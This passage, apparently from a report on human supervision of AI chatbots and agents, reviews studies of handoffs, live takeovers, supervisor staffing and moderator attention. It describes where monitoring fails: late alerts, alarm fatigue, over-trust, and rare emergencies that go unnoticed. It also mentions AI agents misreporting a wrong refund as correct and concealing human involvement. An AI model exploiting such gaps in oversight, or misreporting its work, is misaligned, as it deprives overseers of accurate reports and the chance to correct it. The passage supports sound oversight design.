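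The AI also needs a record of what the worker decided. If the worker has agreed to an exchange but the AI has only the shop's usual policy, it may tell the customer that she does not qualify. The customer needs to know who is answering, too. Asyntai labels each message as coming from the AI or from a named worker, whereas Insighto does not notify the customer of a takeover unless the company writes a message to announce it.

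### The Sona study

Product manuals explain how a handoff should work but not how often one reaches the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, measured this for Sona, a chatbot for psychological well-being. They recruited two groups of American adults through online research panels. The first group, in April 2026, had to be employed or have health insurance. The second, in July, also had to report at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that there would be enough disclosures of suicidal thoughts to test the system.

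Participants answered a fixed questionnaire about depression, which included a question about how often in the past two weeks they had thought they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. Any answer except "not at all" raised an alert. The participant then saw a message with crisis line details and a notice that a team member would be in touch, and the clinicians received a notification in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging app.

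The first clinician to take the case posted an "eyes" emoji to tell the others and then phoned the participant. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed a list of crisis and mental-health services and made up to three more calls over the next three days. In the second phase, clinicians could also send text messages. Unlike the lock in ROOST's Coop, the emoji could not stop two clinicians from calling the same person. Sona's software kept prompting clinicians until they had recorded what happened, and all 365 alerts in the two phases had complete records.

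In the second phase, Sona also had Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic, read each transcript after the conversation ended and raise an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. Until then, only the chatbot could respond. It had instructions to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when several indirect warning signs occurred together. If a participant disclosed a plan ten minutes into an hour-long conversation, the clinicians would not have heard about it for another 50 minutes. The study's response times do not include that delay.

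| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time from alert to first outreach | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Participants reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Participants who completed a risk assessment | 22 | 53 |
| Participants with suicidal thoughts at the time of assessment | 0 | 1 |

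The phase 2 figures cover 30 days. The questionnaire produced 234 of its alerts and the conversations produced 50.

Every alert arrived, and a clinician usually responded within minutes, but most participants with an alert never spoke or wrote to a clinician. Reporting only the delivery rate and response time would make this system look much better than it was.

The response times are also close to a best case. Glasner and colleagues could calculate them for only 91 of the 284 alerts in phase 2. They also scheduled the questionnaire for clinicians' working hours, which were weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. in phase 1 and around the clock on weekdays in phase 2. Conversations did not follow that schedule, and eight of the 50 conversation alerts came on a weekend. They report no separate response times for those eight.

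Text messages probably helped clinicians reach more people in phase 2, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. But some participants had several alerts over the 30 days, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. The two groups also differed in their symptoms, so the rise from 31 to 42 per cent does not measure the effect of texting.

Many of the people whom clinicians could not reach by phone, text or email were still using Sona. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 unreached participants talked to the chatbot again, for a total of 444 further conversations. In phase 2, 55 of the 99 did, for a total of 546. An in-app message from the clinician might have reached some of them, although Glasner and colleagues note that others may have been avoiding contact.

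**How clinicians graded the risk.** Clinicians, not the alerts, determined how much danger a participant was in. They asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, and if the answer to any was yes, they asked whether the participant was having suicidal thoughts at that moment. In phase 1, seven of the 22 people assessed answered yes to at least one of the four questions, and none had current suicidal thoughts. In phase 2, clinicians completed 71 assessments with 53 people. Thirty were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was positive with them. Calling the emergency services after every alert would therefore have sent help to many people who did not need it.

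The one participant with current suicidal thoughts had raised an alert on joining the study but did not answer the clinicians' calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later, the participant raised another alert, replied by text and described concrete plans. The participant declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach their emergency contact. The clinician then referred the participant to the county crisis service, which worked with the police to visit in person. The participant denied suicidal intent and did not go to hospital.

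A month earlier, clinicians had not yet reached this person. If the 99 people still unreached at the end of phase 2 were like the 75 assessed in both phases, one or two of them would have had current suicidal thoughts, though as many as seven would be statistically plausible. The two groups may have differed, because people who avoid a clinician's call could be in more or less danger than those who answer.

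All participants received the same protocol, so the study cannot show whether the calls made anyone safer. In phase 2, 83 people who first reported thoughts of death or self-harm completed the follow-up, and 45 of them no longer reported those thoughts after 30 days. Some of the 45 would probably have improved without a call. Another 50 people who first reported such thoughts did not complete the follow-up.

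The accuracy of Sona's classifier in real use is also uncertain. On a set of test dialogues labelled by clinical experts, it caught all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 that contained no warning signs. The 309 excluded ambiguous conversations, which are most likely to cause mistakes. Glasner and colleagues could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed during the study itself.

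The researchers also interviewed seven participants who had triggered alerts. Several found the contact reassuring, and several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning that a clinician might call. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. We can't learn from these interviews what the people who never answered thought of the calls.

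The paper lists its authors' affiliations as Digital Therapeutics, a New York company, and the psychiatry department at UCLA's medical school. It evaluates Sona's own safety protocol, with Sona's clinical team making the calls, so an independent group should test whether the results hold elsewhere.

### Closing the chatbot when nobody can watch

Sona kept talking to participants whether or not a clinician was available. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) proposes live monitoring for a system that interviews patients about their medical history and recommends an antidepressant. The software would send each exchange, encrypted and without identifying details, to a trained monitor, and the system would close temporarily if no monitor were available.

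The monitor could correct the AI, stop the interview or, with the patient's prior consent, call for help. That would avoid two of Sona's problems, because the monitor would see a disclosure immediately and the patient would still be there. But a person would have to watch every interview. In a test of demand, online advertisements in Virginia brought an earlier version of the system about 55 users a day. If each interview took 20 minutes, that would mean about 18 hours of monitoring a day.

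Alemi and colleagues hope to cover those hours by asking patients to suggest a monitor, whom the software would train. For other patients they would use volunteers, typically trainee clinicians who need experience. A close relative might notice a change that a stranger would miss. But a patient may say less if a relative is watching, and a patient who lives with an abusive partner might feel forced to choose that partner.

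Monitoring had not yet begun when the paper appeared in July 2025, so there are no results to compare with Sona's. The researchers say it is unclear whether human monitoring is efficient or effective, and note that experienced clinicians often misjudge the risk of suicide. If monitors missed most of the danger, closing the system when none were available would reduce patients' access without making them much safer.

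How much harm closing does depends on what users would do instead. A patient who wants advice about antidepressants at 3 a.m. can usually wait until morning, since a clinician has to approve any change of prescription. Closing seems reasonable for that system, and especially for a new one whose failures nobody has studied yet.

The case is weaker for a chatbot that people use for support at night. Closing Sona at weekends would have prevented the conversations that triggered those eight alerts, but not the suicidal thoughts. Some of those participants might have called a crisis line or a friend, and others might have opened a general chatbot with no clinician behind it. No study has compared these outcomes, so a company that closes its service cannot assume its users are safer.

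A partial closure would avoid some of this loss. Without a monitor, the chatbot could still help users find a crisis line or book an appointment, but refuse to begin a long conversation about suicide. It would also need a rule for conversations already under way. If a monitor's connection failed just after a patient disclosed a suicide plan, closing the conversation immediately would cut the patient off at a dangerous moment. The software should give the patient the crisis line's number, page another monitor, and keep the conversation open until that monitor answers.

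## Live takeover of a conversation

In the Sona study, clinicians phoned participants while the chatbot went on talking to them. In a *live takeover*, a person replaces the AI, and the user stays in the same chat or call. The moderator therefore doesn't have to reach the user separately, which was the biggest problem for Sona's clinicians, but does have to join a conversation already under way. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that customers of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, wait about 15 seconds on average for each reply. At that pace, a moderator has hardly any time to read the earlier messages before replying.

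### Milder interventions

Call-centre supervisors have gentler ways to help a human worker. ServiceNow's *Listen, Monitor or Barge in to an agent call* describes how a supervisor can listen silently to a phone call, "whisper" advice that only the worker hears, or join the conversation. Makers of AI agents have copied much of this. A supervisor can also pause an AI agent in mid-sentence, which they wouldn't normally do to a human worker.

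The mildest option is to watch the conversation without stepping in. In Salesforce's customer-service software, supervisors can see a live list of the AI's conversations and open one to read messages as they arrive, according to UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*. This suits a moderator who isn't sure anything is wrong, but every reply still reaches the customer. It helps to decide beforehand what would be reason to step in, such as the AI giving the same wrong answer twice.

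A moderator can also advise the AI without the user seeing. The Agent Operations Center from Cresta, a maker of contact-centre software, lets supervisors monitor, guide or replace an AI agent. Supervisors can tell the agent what to do next or send the customer a message through it, according to Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center*. For example, if an airline's AI agent refuses to waive a fee for a passenger whose father has died, the supervisor can tell it to do so and let it write the reply.

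That takes seconds, and the passenger doesn't have to start again with someone new. But the AI may misapply the instruction. Human workers can get private tips too, as Salesforce's *Empower Your Team with Real-Time Supervision* explains, and a worker who thinks a tip is wrong can say so. An AI agent may follow a wrong tip without objecting, so the supervisor should check the next reply. The message also looks like the AI's own, although a person made the decision. Few people would mind in this case, but a user who asks whether any human is reading deserves a truthful answer, which the AI may not give.

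Pausing the AI holds back its next message or action while the moderator reads the conversation. Users in a text chat are likely to take half a minute of silence for slow typing, but to think something is broken after five minutes. The software should therefore tell the user that the reply will take a little longer, and call another moderator if the first one doesn't act.

Ending the chat is the bluntest option. Supervisors using Kore.ai's contact-centre software can "force-close" a conversation, according to its manual page *Supervisor Tools*. This stops a user who is extracting dangerous instructions from the AI, but it is a poor way to help a user in trouble because it leaves them with nobody to talk to.

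Moderators should generally choose the mildest intervention that will stop the harm in time, because a takeover occupies one of them for the rest of the conversation. The milder options are not enough, though, when the user needs a person to talk to.

### A takeover step by step

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's AI agent to move her stay from Friday to Saturday. The booking system cannot change dates, so the agent has to cancel the old booking and make a new one. While it works, she mentions that she uses a wheelchair. The agent replies that it has found her a room up two flights of stairs, and her answer sets off an alert.

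The moderator begins by claiming the conversation, which locks out colleagues. In a live conversation, the same click should also stop the AI. If claiming and stopping are separate buttons, the AI can send another message between the two clicks.

When a moderator takes over, the AI may already be writing its next message. The software should discard any unsent draft and show the moderator the last message that reached the user. Otherwise the user might read the moderator's apology and then, two seconds later, a cheerful message from the AI. Any message the user sends during the changeover must go to the moderator. If the AI's words appear on the user's screen as it writes them, the software should mark a half-finished sentence as withdrawn.

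Next, the moderator needs to settle any action under way. The agent has sent the booking system a request to cancel Friday, which the system has not yet confirmed. Blocking the agent now may leave the guest with no room, and resending the new booking may give her two. The takeover screen should list each action as finished, under way or planned, so that the moderator can decide whether to let it finish, cancel it or reverse it. Developers can also give each request a unique number so that the booking system ignores repeats.

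A moderator who takes over should tell the guest that a person is now replying. Takeover tools do not always ensure this. In a sample chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer who had paid 653 for a product was refunded only 598, and the AI said there was no problem. A worker took over after the AI's third message, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the difference. The worker never mentioned being a new person and used the same "Dear" as the AI. The customer was delighted, but someone who has just had a wrong answer from a machine has good reason to want to know that a human is checking it.

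The moderator's first proper reply should address the guest's last message, which may have little to do with the alert. If the moderator needs three minutes to read the conversation, a short message saying so will keep the guest from leaving. Here the moderator might write, "I'm looking for a step-free room for Saturday, and I'll make sure you have one before anything else changes."

The takeover ends when the moderator closes the conversation or returns it to the AI. On Taobao, the worker always finishes the chat. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, a human expert watches the agent and takes control when it makes a serious error, goes well off course or may be about to do something irreversible. The expert corrects the work and returns control to the agent, which continues from what is now on the screen. This works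 only if the agent checks what has changed. Otherwise, a hotel-booking agent might resume its old plan and cancel the room the moderator had just booked.

### Agents that act

When a chatbot can only send messages, a moderator who takes over can usually correct its mistake in the next message, as long as the user has not already acted on its advice. If an agent can also take actions, it may have emailed the wrong customer or refunded the wrong order before the moderator steps in, and taking over the conversation does not reverse those actions.

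Agents can also take many steps between messages, so a moderator may have a lot to catch up on and no natural moment to intervene. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested agents that do back-office work for a simulated online shop. The failed attempts in the main test averaged 66 steps. Written out for a reader, each attempt came to about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would probably take a person at least half an hour to read.

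A moderator does not always have to find the original mistake. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and is about to pay the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would have prevented the error, but the moderator can still correct the amount at step 40. By step 41 the agent has paid the refund, and the moderator has to repair the damage some other way. This is a strong reason to hold irreversible actions until someone approves them. But the simulated agents reached such an action 17 times per attempt on average, so a moderator who approved every one would have little time for anything else.

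*ProSoftArena* gave agents a way to ask for a person when they were unsure and found that they rarely used it. The test dates from January 2026, and newer agents may ask more often, but a company should not rely on an agent's request as its only alert.

### Google's Supervisor assist

Google Cloud's *User guide* to Supervisor assist for AI agents describes how a takeover works on the telephone. The software scans every call and shows supervisors only those that match a rule. Supervisors mark themselves as available, and the software assigns calls to them in turn. A supervisor who thinks the AI is failing presses "Transfer to agent", where "agent" means a human worker. This starts a script the developer wrote. The AI tells the caller it is fetching a person and transfers the call to a phone number.

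The call therefore goes to whoever answers that number, who may not be the supervisor who followed it and may know nothing about it. The setup includes an automatic summary of the conversation, which should help if it reaches that person in time. Similarly, UnofficialSF reports that Salesforce's "Transfer to Rep" button removes the AI from the conversation and takes the conversation off the supervisor's live list, while the software routes the customer to somebody else. The supervisor may not find out if nobody accepts the transfer.

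Google's sample script announces the transfer first, then leaves a blank where the developer must add the transfer itself. If the developer forgets, the announcement becomes another false promise that a person is coming. For another type of AI agent, the developer instructs the model in its prompt to end the session as "escalated" when a customer asks for a person. Models don't always follow instructions, so developers should test this with callers who ask indirectly or angrily.

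A supervisor sees only the calls that the rules select. Companies can base these rules on the customer's sentiment, an "AI coach" that checks for conditions the company has written, or both. According to Google Cloud's *User guide* to the version for supervising human workers, each customer message gets a sentiment score from −1 (worst) to 1, and the software also keeps a running score for the conversation. In one of Google's examples, the latest message scores −1, but the running score is about −0.5 because an earlier message was neutral. If nine neutral messages had come first, a simple average would be −0.1, so a rule based on such an average could miss a customer who suddenly loses their temper.

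Google Cloud advertises that supervisors can intervene "before a customer becomes frustrated". A sentiment rule can hardly achieve that, because it fires only after the customer sounds unhappy. A condition such as "the AI has asked for the same booking number twice" could fire sooner. Alibaba's experiment offers some evidence of how much a late alert matters.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba tested live takeovers in chats with Taobao customers in August 2024, with 647 remote customer-service workers. For the first two weeks, the workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them, chosen at random by employee number, supervised an AI agent in the chats that Alibaba's software classified as standard enough for it, and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 continued without the agent. Over the month, the 647 workers handled or supervised 680,676 chats, of which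 39,432 (5.8 per cent) were eligible for AI.

Two algorithms monitored the AI's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests the AI could not handle. When either found a problem, the software transferred the chat to the supervising worker. Workers could also take over on their own judgment.

Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed after 15 August. In chats eligible for AI, average duration fell by 16.8 per cent and customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale among the supervising workers, relative to the others. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change in the main analysis, but rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour version.

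The workers' other chats improved even though the AI took no part in them. Duration fell by 1.8 per cent and ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers also switched away from these chats slightly less often, so the AI had probably freed some of their attention.

Across all chats, average ratings did not clearly change, because a small gain in many chats offset a large loss in a few. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once more than about 18 per cent of chats were eligible for AI handling. The threshold could be higher, since an AI that took on more work might free more of the workers' attention.

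Random assignment makes these overall results fairly trustworthy. To study the takeovers, Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 of the supervised chats by how the worker came to step in. They matched each of these chats to one that a worker without the AI had handled from the start, using twelve variables such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message.

| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
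|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert: the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional alert: the customer seemed frustrated | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker's own decision | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

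The durations in the table differ from the published ones because the paper reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is nearly right only for small changes. When converted, its fall of 64.6 per cent in chats without a takeover becomes about 48 per cent, and its overall fall of 16.8 per cent becomes 15.5 per cent.

Workers took over about two-thirds of the chats. After a technical alert, they needed extra time, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. After an emotional alert, the chats took 50% longer and quality fell on both measures.

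The last row of the table shows that customers whom the AI served alone came back no more often than usual but gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked the AI's way of communicating. Weighted by the number of chats, this group accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, while the emotional alerts account for less than a fifth. Most of the fall would therefore have remained even if human agents had perfectly handled every chat they took over because a customer was angry.

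### Why the emotional takeovers went badly

Wang and colleagues blame late alerts and reduced effort. Emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's frustration had built up. Workers then seemed to try less hard, perhaps because they thought they couldn't save the chat. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alert, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. Their messages also contained fewer useful questions and weaker solutions, but about as much empathy, according to a language model's scores.

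There is stronger evidence that workers took over emotional chats later than that they put less effort into them. Workers handled only 43 per cent of the exchanges in the emotional chats, compared with 65 per cent in the technical ones, mainly because the AI had already had more turns. Judging by the averages, the AI had about seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional takeover and about three before a technical one. After taking over, workers had a similar number of exchanges in both, averaging 5.1 in emotional chats and 5.5 in technical ones. They may also have asked fewer questions in the emotional chats because the customer had already answered them.

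Pay is another possible reason. Wang and colleagues describe pay for AI-eligible chats as based only on volume, whereas pay for workers' other chats depended partly on quality. A worker would therefore earn as much from an AI-eligible chat that the AI finished alone as from one that required ten difficult minutes with an angry customer.

The comparison has a more serious weakness. Alibaba randomised the workers but not the reasons for takeover, and the matching used only what was known when each chat began. All the customers in the emotional group later became frustrated, but only a few of their matches in the other group did.

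Suppose one customer in ten gets angry no matter who answers, and angry customers give a rating of 2 while the rest give 4. The angry customers in the AI's chats would average 2 and their matches 3.8. The takeovers would appear to have lowered ratings by 1.8 points, even though neither the AI nor the worker had done anything wrong. The real loss after emotional alerts is therefore probably smaller than 0.928. In the chats without a takeover, the bias should raise ratings relative to the matches, because the algorithms had found nothing wrong with those customers, so their low ratings are harder to attribute to bias.

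The case for stepping in early has a similar problem. Ratings fell less when workers took over on their own initiative, usually earlier in the chat, than when the software sent an emotional alert. But Alibaba's records do not show which of those takeovers involved upset customers. If 56 per cent did, and had the same results as takeovers after emotional alerts, while the rest had the same results as takeovers after technical alerts, ratings would still have fallen by about 0.52 points. In that case, the earlier timing might have made no difference.

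Customers also rated only 17 per cent of all chats. The emotional comparison uses 446 ratings and the comparison for the workers' own takeovers uses 418, counting both the AI's chats and the chats matched to them. With so few ratings, the gap of 0.4 points between the two results could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for early takeover, though the policy is still sensible because customers are unlikely to enjoy repeating a complaint many times.

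One response would be to have some workers only supervise. Wang and colleagues expect that these workers would notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But they would also spend their days with people the AI had already annoyed, and could gradually forget how to handle ordinary chats. The other workers would no longer supervise, so the company might lose the gain in their ratings.

Alibaba built the AI in May 2024, and models have improved greatly since. A current system would probably need a person in far fewer than two-thirds of such chats. The technical results are therefore more out of date than the emotional ones, which depend partly on how people treat angry customers.

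### Replaying an agent's failures

Canale and Soulis can run the same chat in their simulated shop twice, once with a takeover and once without, which Alibaba could not do. Before an agent issues a refund, cancels an order, sends an email, changes the stock records or declares the task finished, the software pauses and shows the supervisor everything that has happened so far. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but may intervene only once per run and does not know whether the run would fail without intervention.

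To score an intervention, the software restores the shop to its state just before the agent's original action, takes the supervisor's replacement action and lets the agent continue by itself. It does this five times, then repeats the process five times with the original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original. If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the replacement and one of five with the original, the intervention scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

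The second set of attempts is essential because agents sometimes recover without help. When the software replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps in failed runs, 27.7 per cent of the new attempts succeeded. A company that credits its moderators with every success after a takeover will therefore overstate their effect.

All five supervisors in Canale and Soulis's study were AI models, so the results do not show how well a human moderator would do.

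The models monitored 87 runs, 62 of which would have failed without intervention. They intervened in nearly all of those 62 and raised the agent's success rate by 31 to 46 points. In the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, they intervened between one and eight times, with almost no effect on the outcome. With 5 points deducted for each intervention, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score, 29.1, and GPT-6.1 Sol the lowest, 18.1.

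A working service would have far fewer failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came second, intervened in all 62 failing runs and in three of the 25 successful ones. At those rates, if only 2 per cent of runs failed, about six in seven of its interventions would be unnecessary. The unnecessary interventions did little harm in the simulation, but they might burden a person who has to approve each one or a customer who has to wait.

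A wrong correction can also make things worse. In a companion test, models saw an entire failed run and chose one action to change. For one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash raised a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent had recovered in three of five attempts with its original amount but failed in all five with the new one. For five of the 62 failed runs, none of the 13 models found a single change that worked. In a real shop, a person would probably have to take over such a task and finish it.

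Four models were tested on both diagnosing failing runs afterwards and stepping in live. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on diagnosis but only 30.6 on live intervention, while the other three showed no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in earlier than the other supervisors, and 81 per cent of its live interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The agent then carried on alone and could repeat its mistake.

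This seems to conflict with the advice to take over early, but a Taobao worker who stepped in early stayed until the end of the chat, while the simulated supervisor made one change and left. The supervisor was one model in one simulated shop, and human moderators may behave differently. Still, a company should not assume that its best reviewers of finished conversations will also be best at live takeovers. A moderator who makes an agent look up the refund policy should stay to check that it refunds the right amount.

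## How much one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of conversations or agents that one person can supervise at once. It is limited because a moderator who stays with one agent, for example until it has refunded the right amount, cannot watch the others. Companies need to estimate fan-out to decide how many moderators to hire, and the usual formula comes from research on people who operate several robots.

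### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator stops paying attention to it. *Interaction effort* is roughly how long the operator must then spend on it. The operator can help other robots during the neglect time, so:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

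Suppose a shop's AI agent can run a chat for 6 minutes before it needs a moderator, who then takes 1.5 minutes to fix the problem. In those 6 minutes, the moderator can help with four other chats. Adding the first chat gives a fan-out of 6 / 1.5 + 1 = 5.

Some researchers leave out the "plus one". *FleetScape* (2026), which used fan-out to choose the number of drones per pilot, divides the average interval between interactions by the interaction time. In the shop example, the interval is 7.5 minutes if it is measured from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, so the answer is again five. A company that uses this version but enters 6 minutes will get four.

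The moderator can manage five chats only if they need help one after another. Suppose instead that both times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution from the queue example. Two or more of the five chats would then need the moderator at once 55 per cent of the time, and a chat would wait nearly two minutes on average for the moderator. Customers used to a reply every 15 seconds, as on Taobao, might well leave. The moderator would still be idle a fifth of the time, because sometimes no chat needs help. With three chats, the average wait would fall to about 40 seconds.

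A low average workload can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper acknowledges that these averages do not establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one operator supervising several drones. Drones waited while the operator reoriented, while other drones were ahead of them in the queue, and while the operator had lost track of what was happening. The predicted number of drones one operator could supervise fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because the operator lost track. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where the operator handled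 only exceptions. Reductions of that size would cut the shop's five chats to about three, or at worst fewer than two.

Interaction effort also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has more to remember. If a moderator needs 2 minutes instead of 1.5 to resume a half-forgotten chat, fan-out drops from five to four. In simulated searches by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They thought the number depended heavily on the task, so a company should not adopt eight as a staffing rule.

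Fan-out also depends on how much the moderator trusts the AI. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. A moderator who checks every chat after 3 minutes, when the AI could run alone for 6, has a fan-out of only three. One who waits 12 minutes leaves customers with a failing AI for the last 6 minutes. The two most common older models do not make this distinction, and both overestimated fan-out in the paper's experiment.

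A company also cannot work out fan-out from a model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review about a third more of one system's work than of the other's (39.2 per cent compared with 29.6 per cent).

### Five premises behind human supervision

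Companies often answer worries about an AI system by pointing out that a person supervises it. For the supervisor to prevent a harm, five things must be true:

1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. They notice it in time.
3. They judge it correctly.
4. They have the power to act.
5. Their action helps.

Suppose every moderator has the power to act. They notice 80 per cent of problems, are in time for 70 per cent, judge 85 per cent correctly and take an action that helps in 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but none looks alarming. If the four steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

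0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.43

The moderators would prevent fewer than half of the harms. In practice the failures probably overlap, since a tired moderator may notice a problem late and also misjudge it. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the moderators would prevent 70 per cent of the harms, which is the success rate of the weakest step. They would prevent 25 per cent if no two failures occurred in the same case.

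Preventing 43 per cent of harms is still worthwhile, but it is a poor reason to remove other safeguards. The same calculation can guide spending. Reaching 90 per cent of problems in time, instead of 70, would raise the total to 55 per cent, while a detector that missed nothing would raise it to 54.

### Noticing problems during a long watch

Detectors flag many problems, but moderators who watch live conversations or read long transcripts still have to spot others themselves. Psychologists have studied similar work since 1943, when Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly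 after that.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment they describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. This is good evidence for scheduling breaks and telling moderators what they missed. The half-hour figure is less useful for setting the length of a shift, because conversations vary far more than the movement of a clock hand.

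Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from background noise, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking. An "I need to see more" button might help moderators who are reluctant to report, but not those who have stopped looking.

People are more likely to miss something rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

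*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a later study in which people missed even rarer targets more often. Players in a game searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. In the queue example, 1.8 per cent of alerts were urgent, compared with only 0.01 per cent of all conversations. Reading a conversation is different from searching a picture, but if the same effect applies, a more precise detector both gives moderators fewer alerts to read and makes them less likely to miss the urgent ones.

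Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a way to help people notice rare targets. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, and only one in ten of the real trials contained a T. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the real trials and raised few false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped with targets that resembled the added ones.

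Hidden test cases could therefore help moderators find real emergencies, as well as measure how many they miss. But tests about suicide might do little to help a moderator recognise stalking. Test cases also can't replace a second reader in every setting. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve on having two people screen each case.

Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when people were made to wait before answering, and also when they were shown which parts of the image they had not looked at. One possible explanation is that people's minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of 60 people during searches. If so, a compulsory 30-second delay on the "dismiss" button would give a bored moderator more time to get distracted.

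### Alarm fatigue and over-trust

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms after many false ones, and it could affect moderators. In the queue example, a moderator who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 98 per cent of the time but would miss every real problem the alerts flagged. Managers who measure only overall accuracy would still rate that moderator as excellent.

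Network-security analysts have a similar job. They sift through many alerts, most of them false. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous. The similarity makes alarm fatigue a reasonable worry for chatbot moderators, but it doesn't show how many emergencies they miss because of it.

People who supervise agents can also tire of requests for permission and, after approving many of them, stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the problem can exist long before anything goes wrong. A year without incidents may mean that the reviewers are careful, or that the agent has not yet asked for anything dangerous.

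A moderator who trusts a system too much may accept its answers without checking them, a tendency called *automation bias*. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. If so, making the evidence easy to open would help more than warning moderators to be sceptical.

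Experts over-trust AI too. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident even as they missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A moderator makes the same mistake by checking that an agent was polite and followed the refund script, but not opening the trace to see how much it refunded.

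Moderators learn to ignore alerts from a detector that flags too much (alarm fatigue). If it rarely flags anything, they may assume that a conversation without an alert is safe (over-trust). Adjusting the detector's threshold can reduce one problem but worsen the other, so moderators also need regular feedback on both its false alarms and its misses.

### The manipulative-pages study

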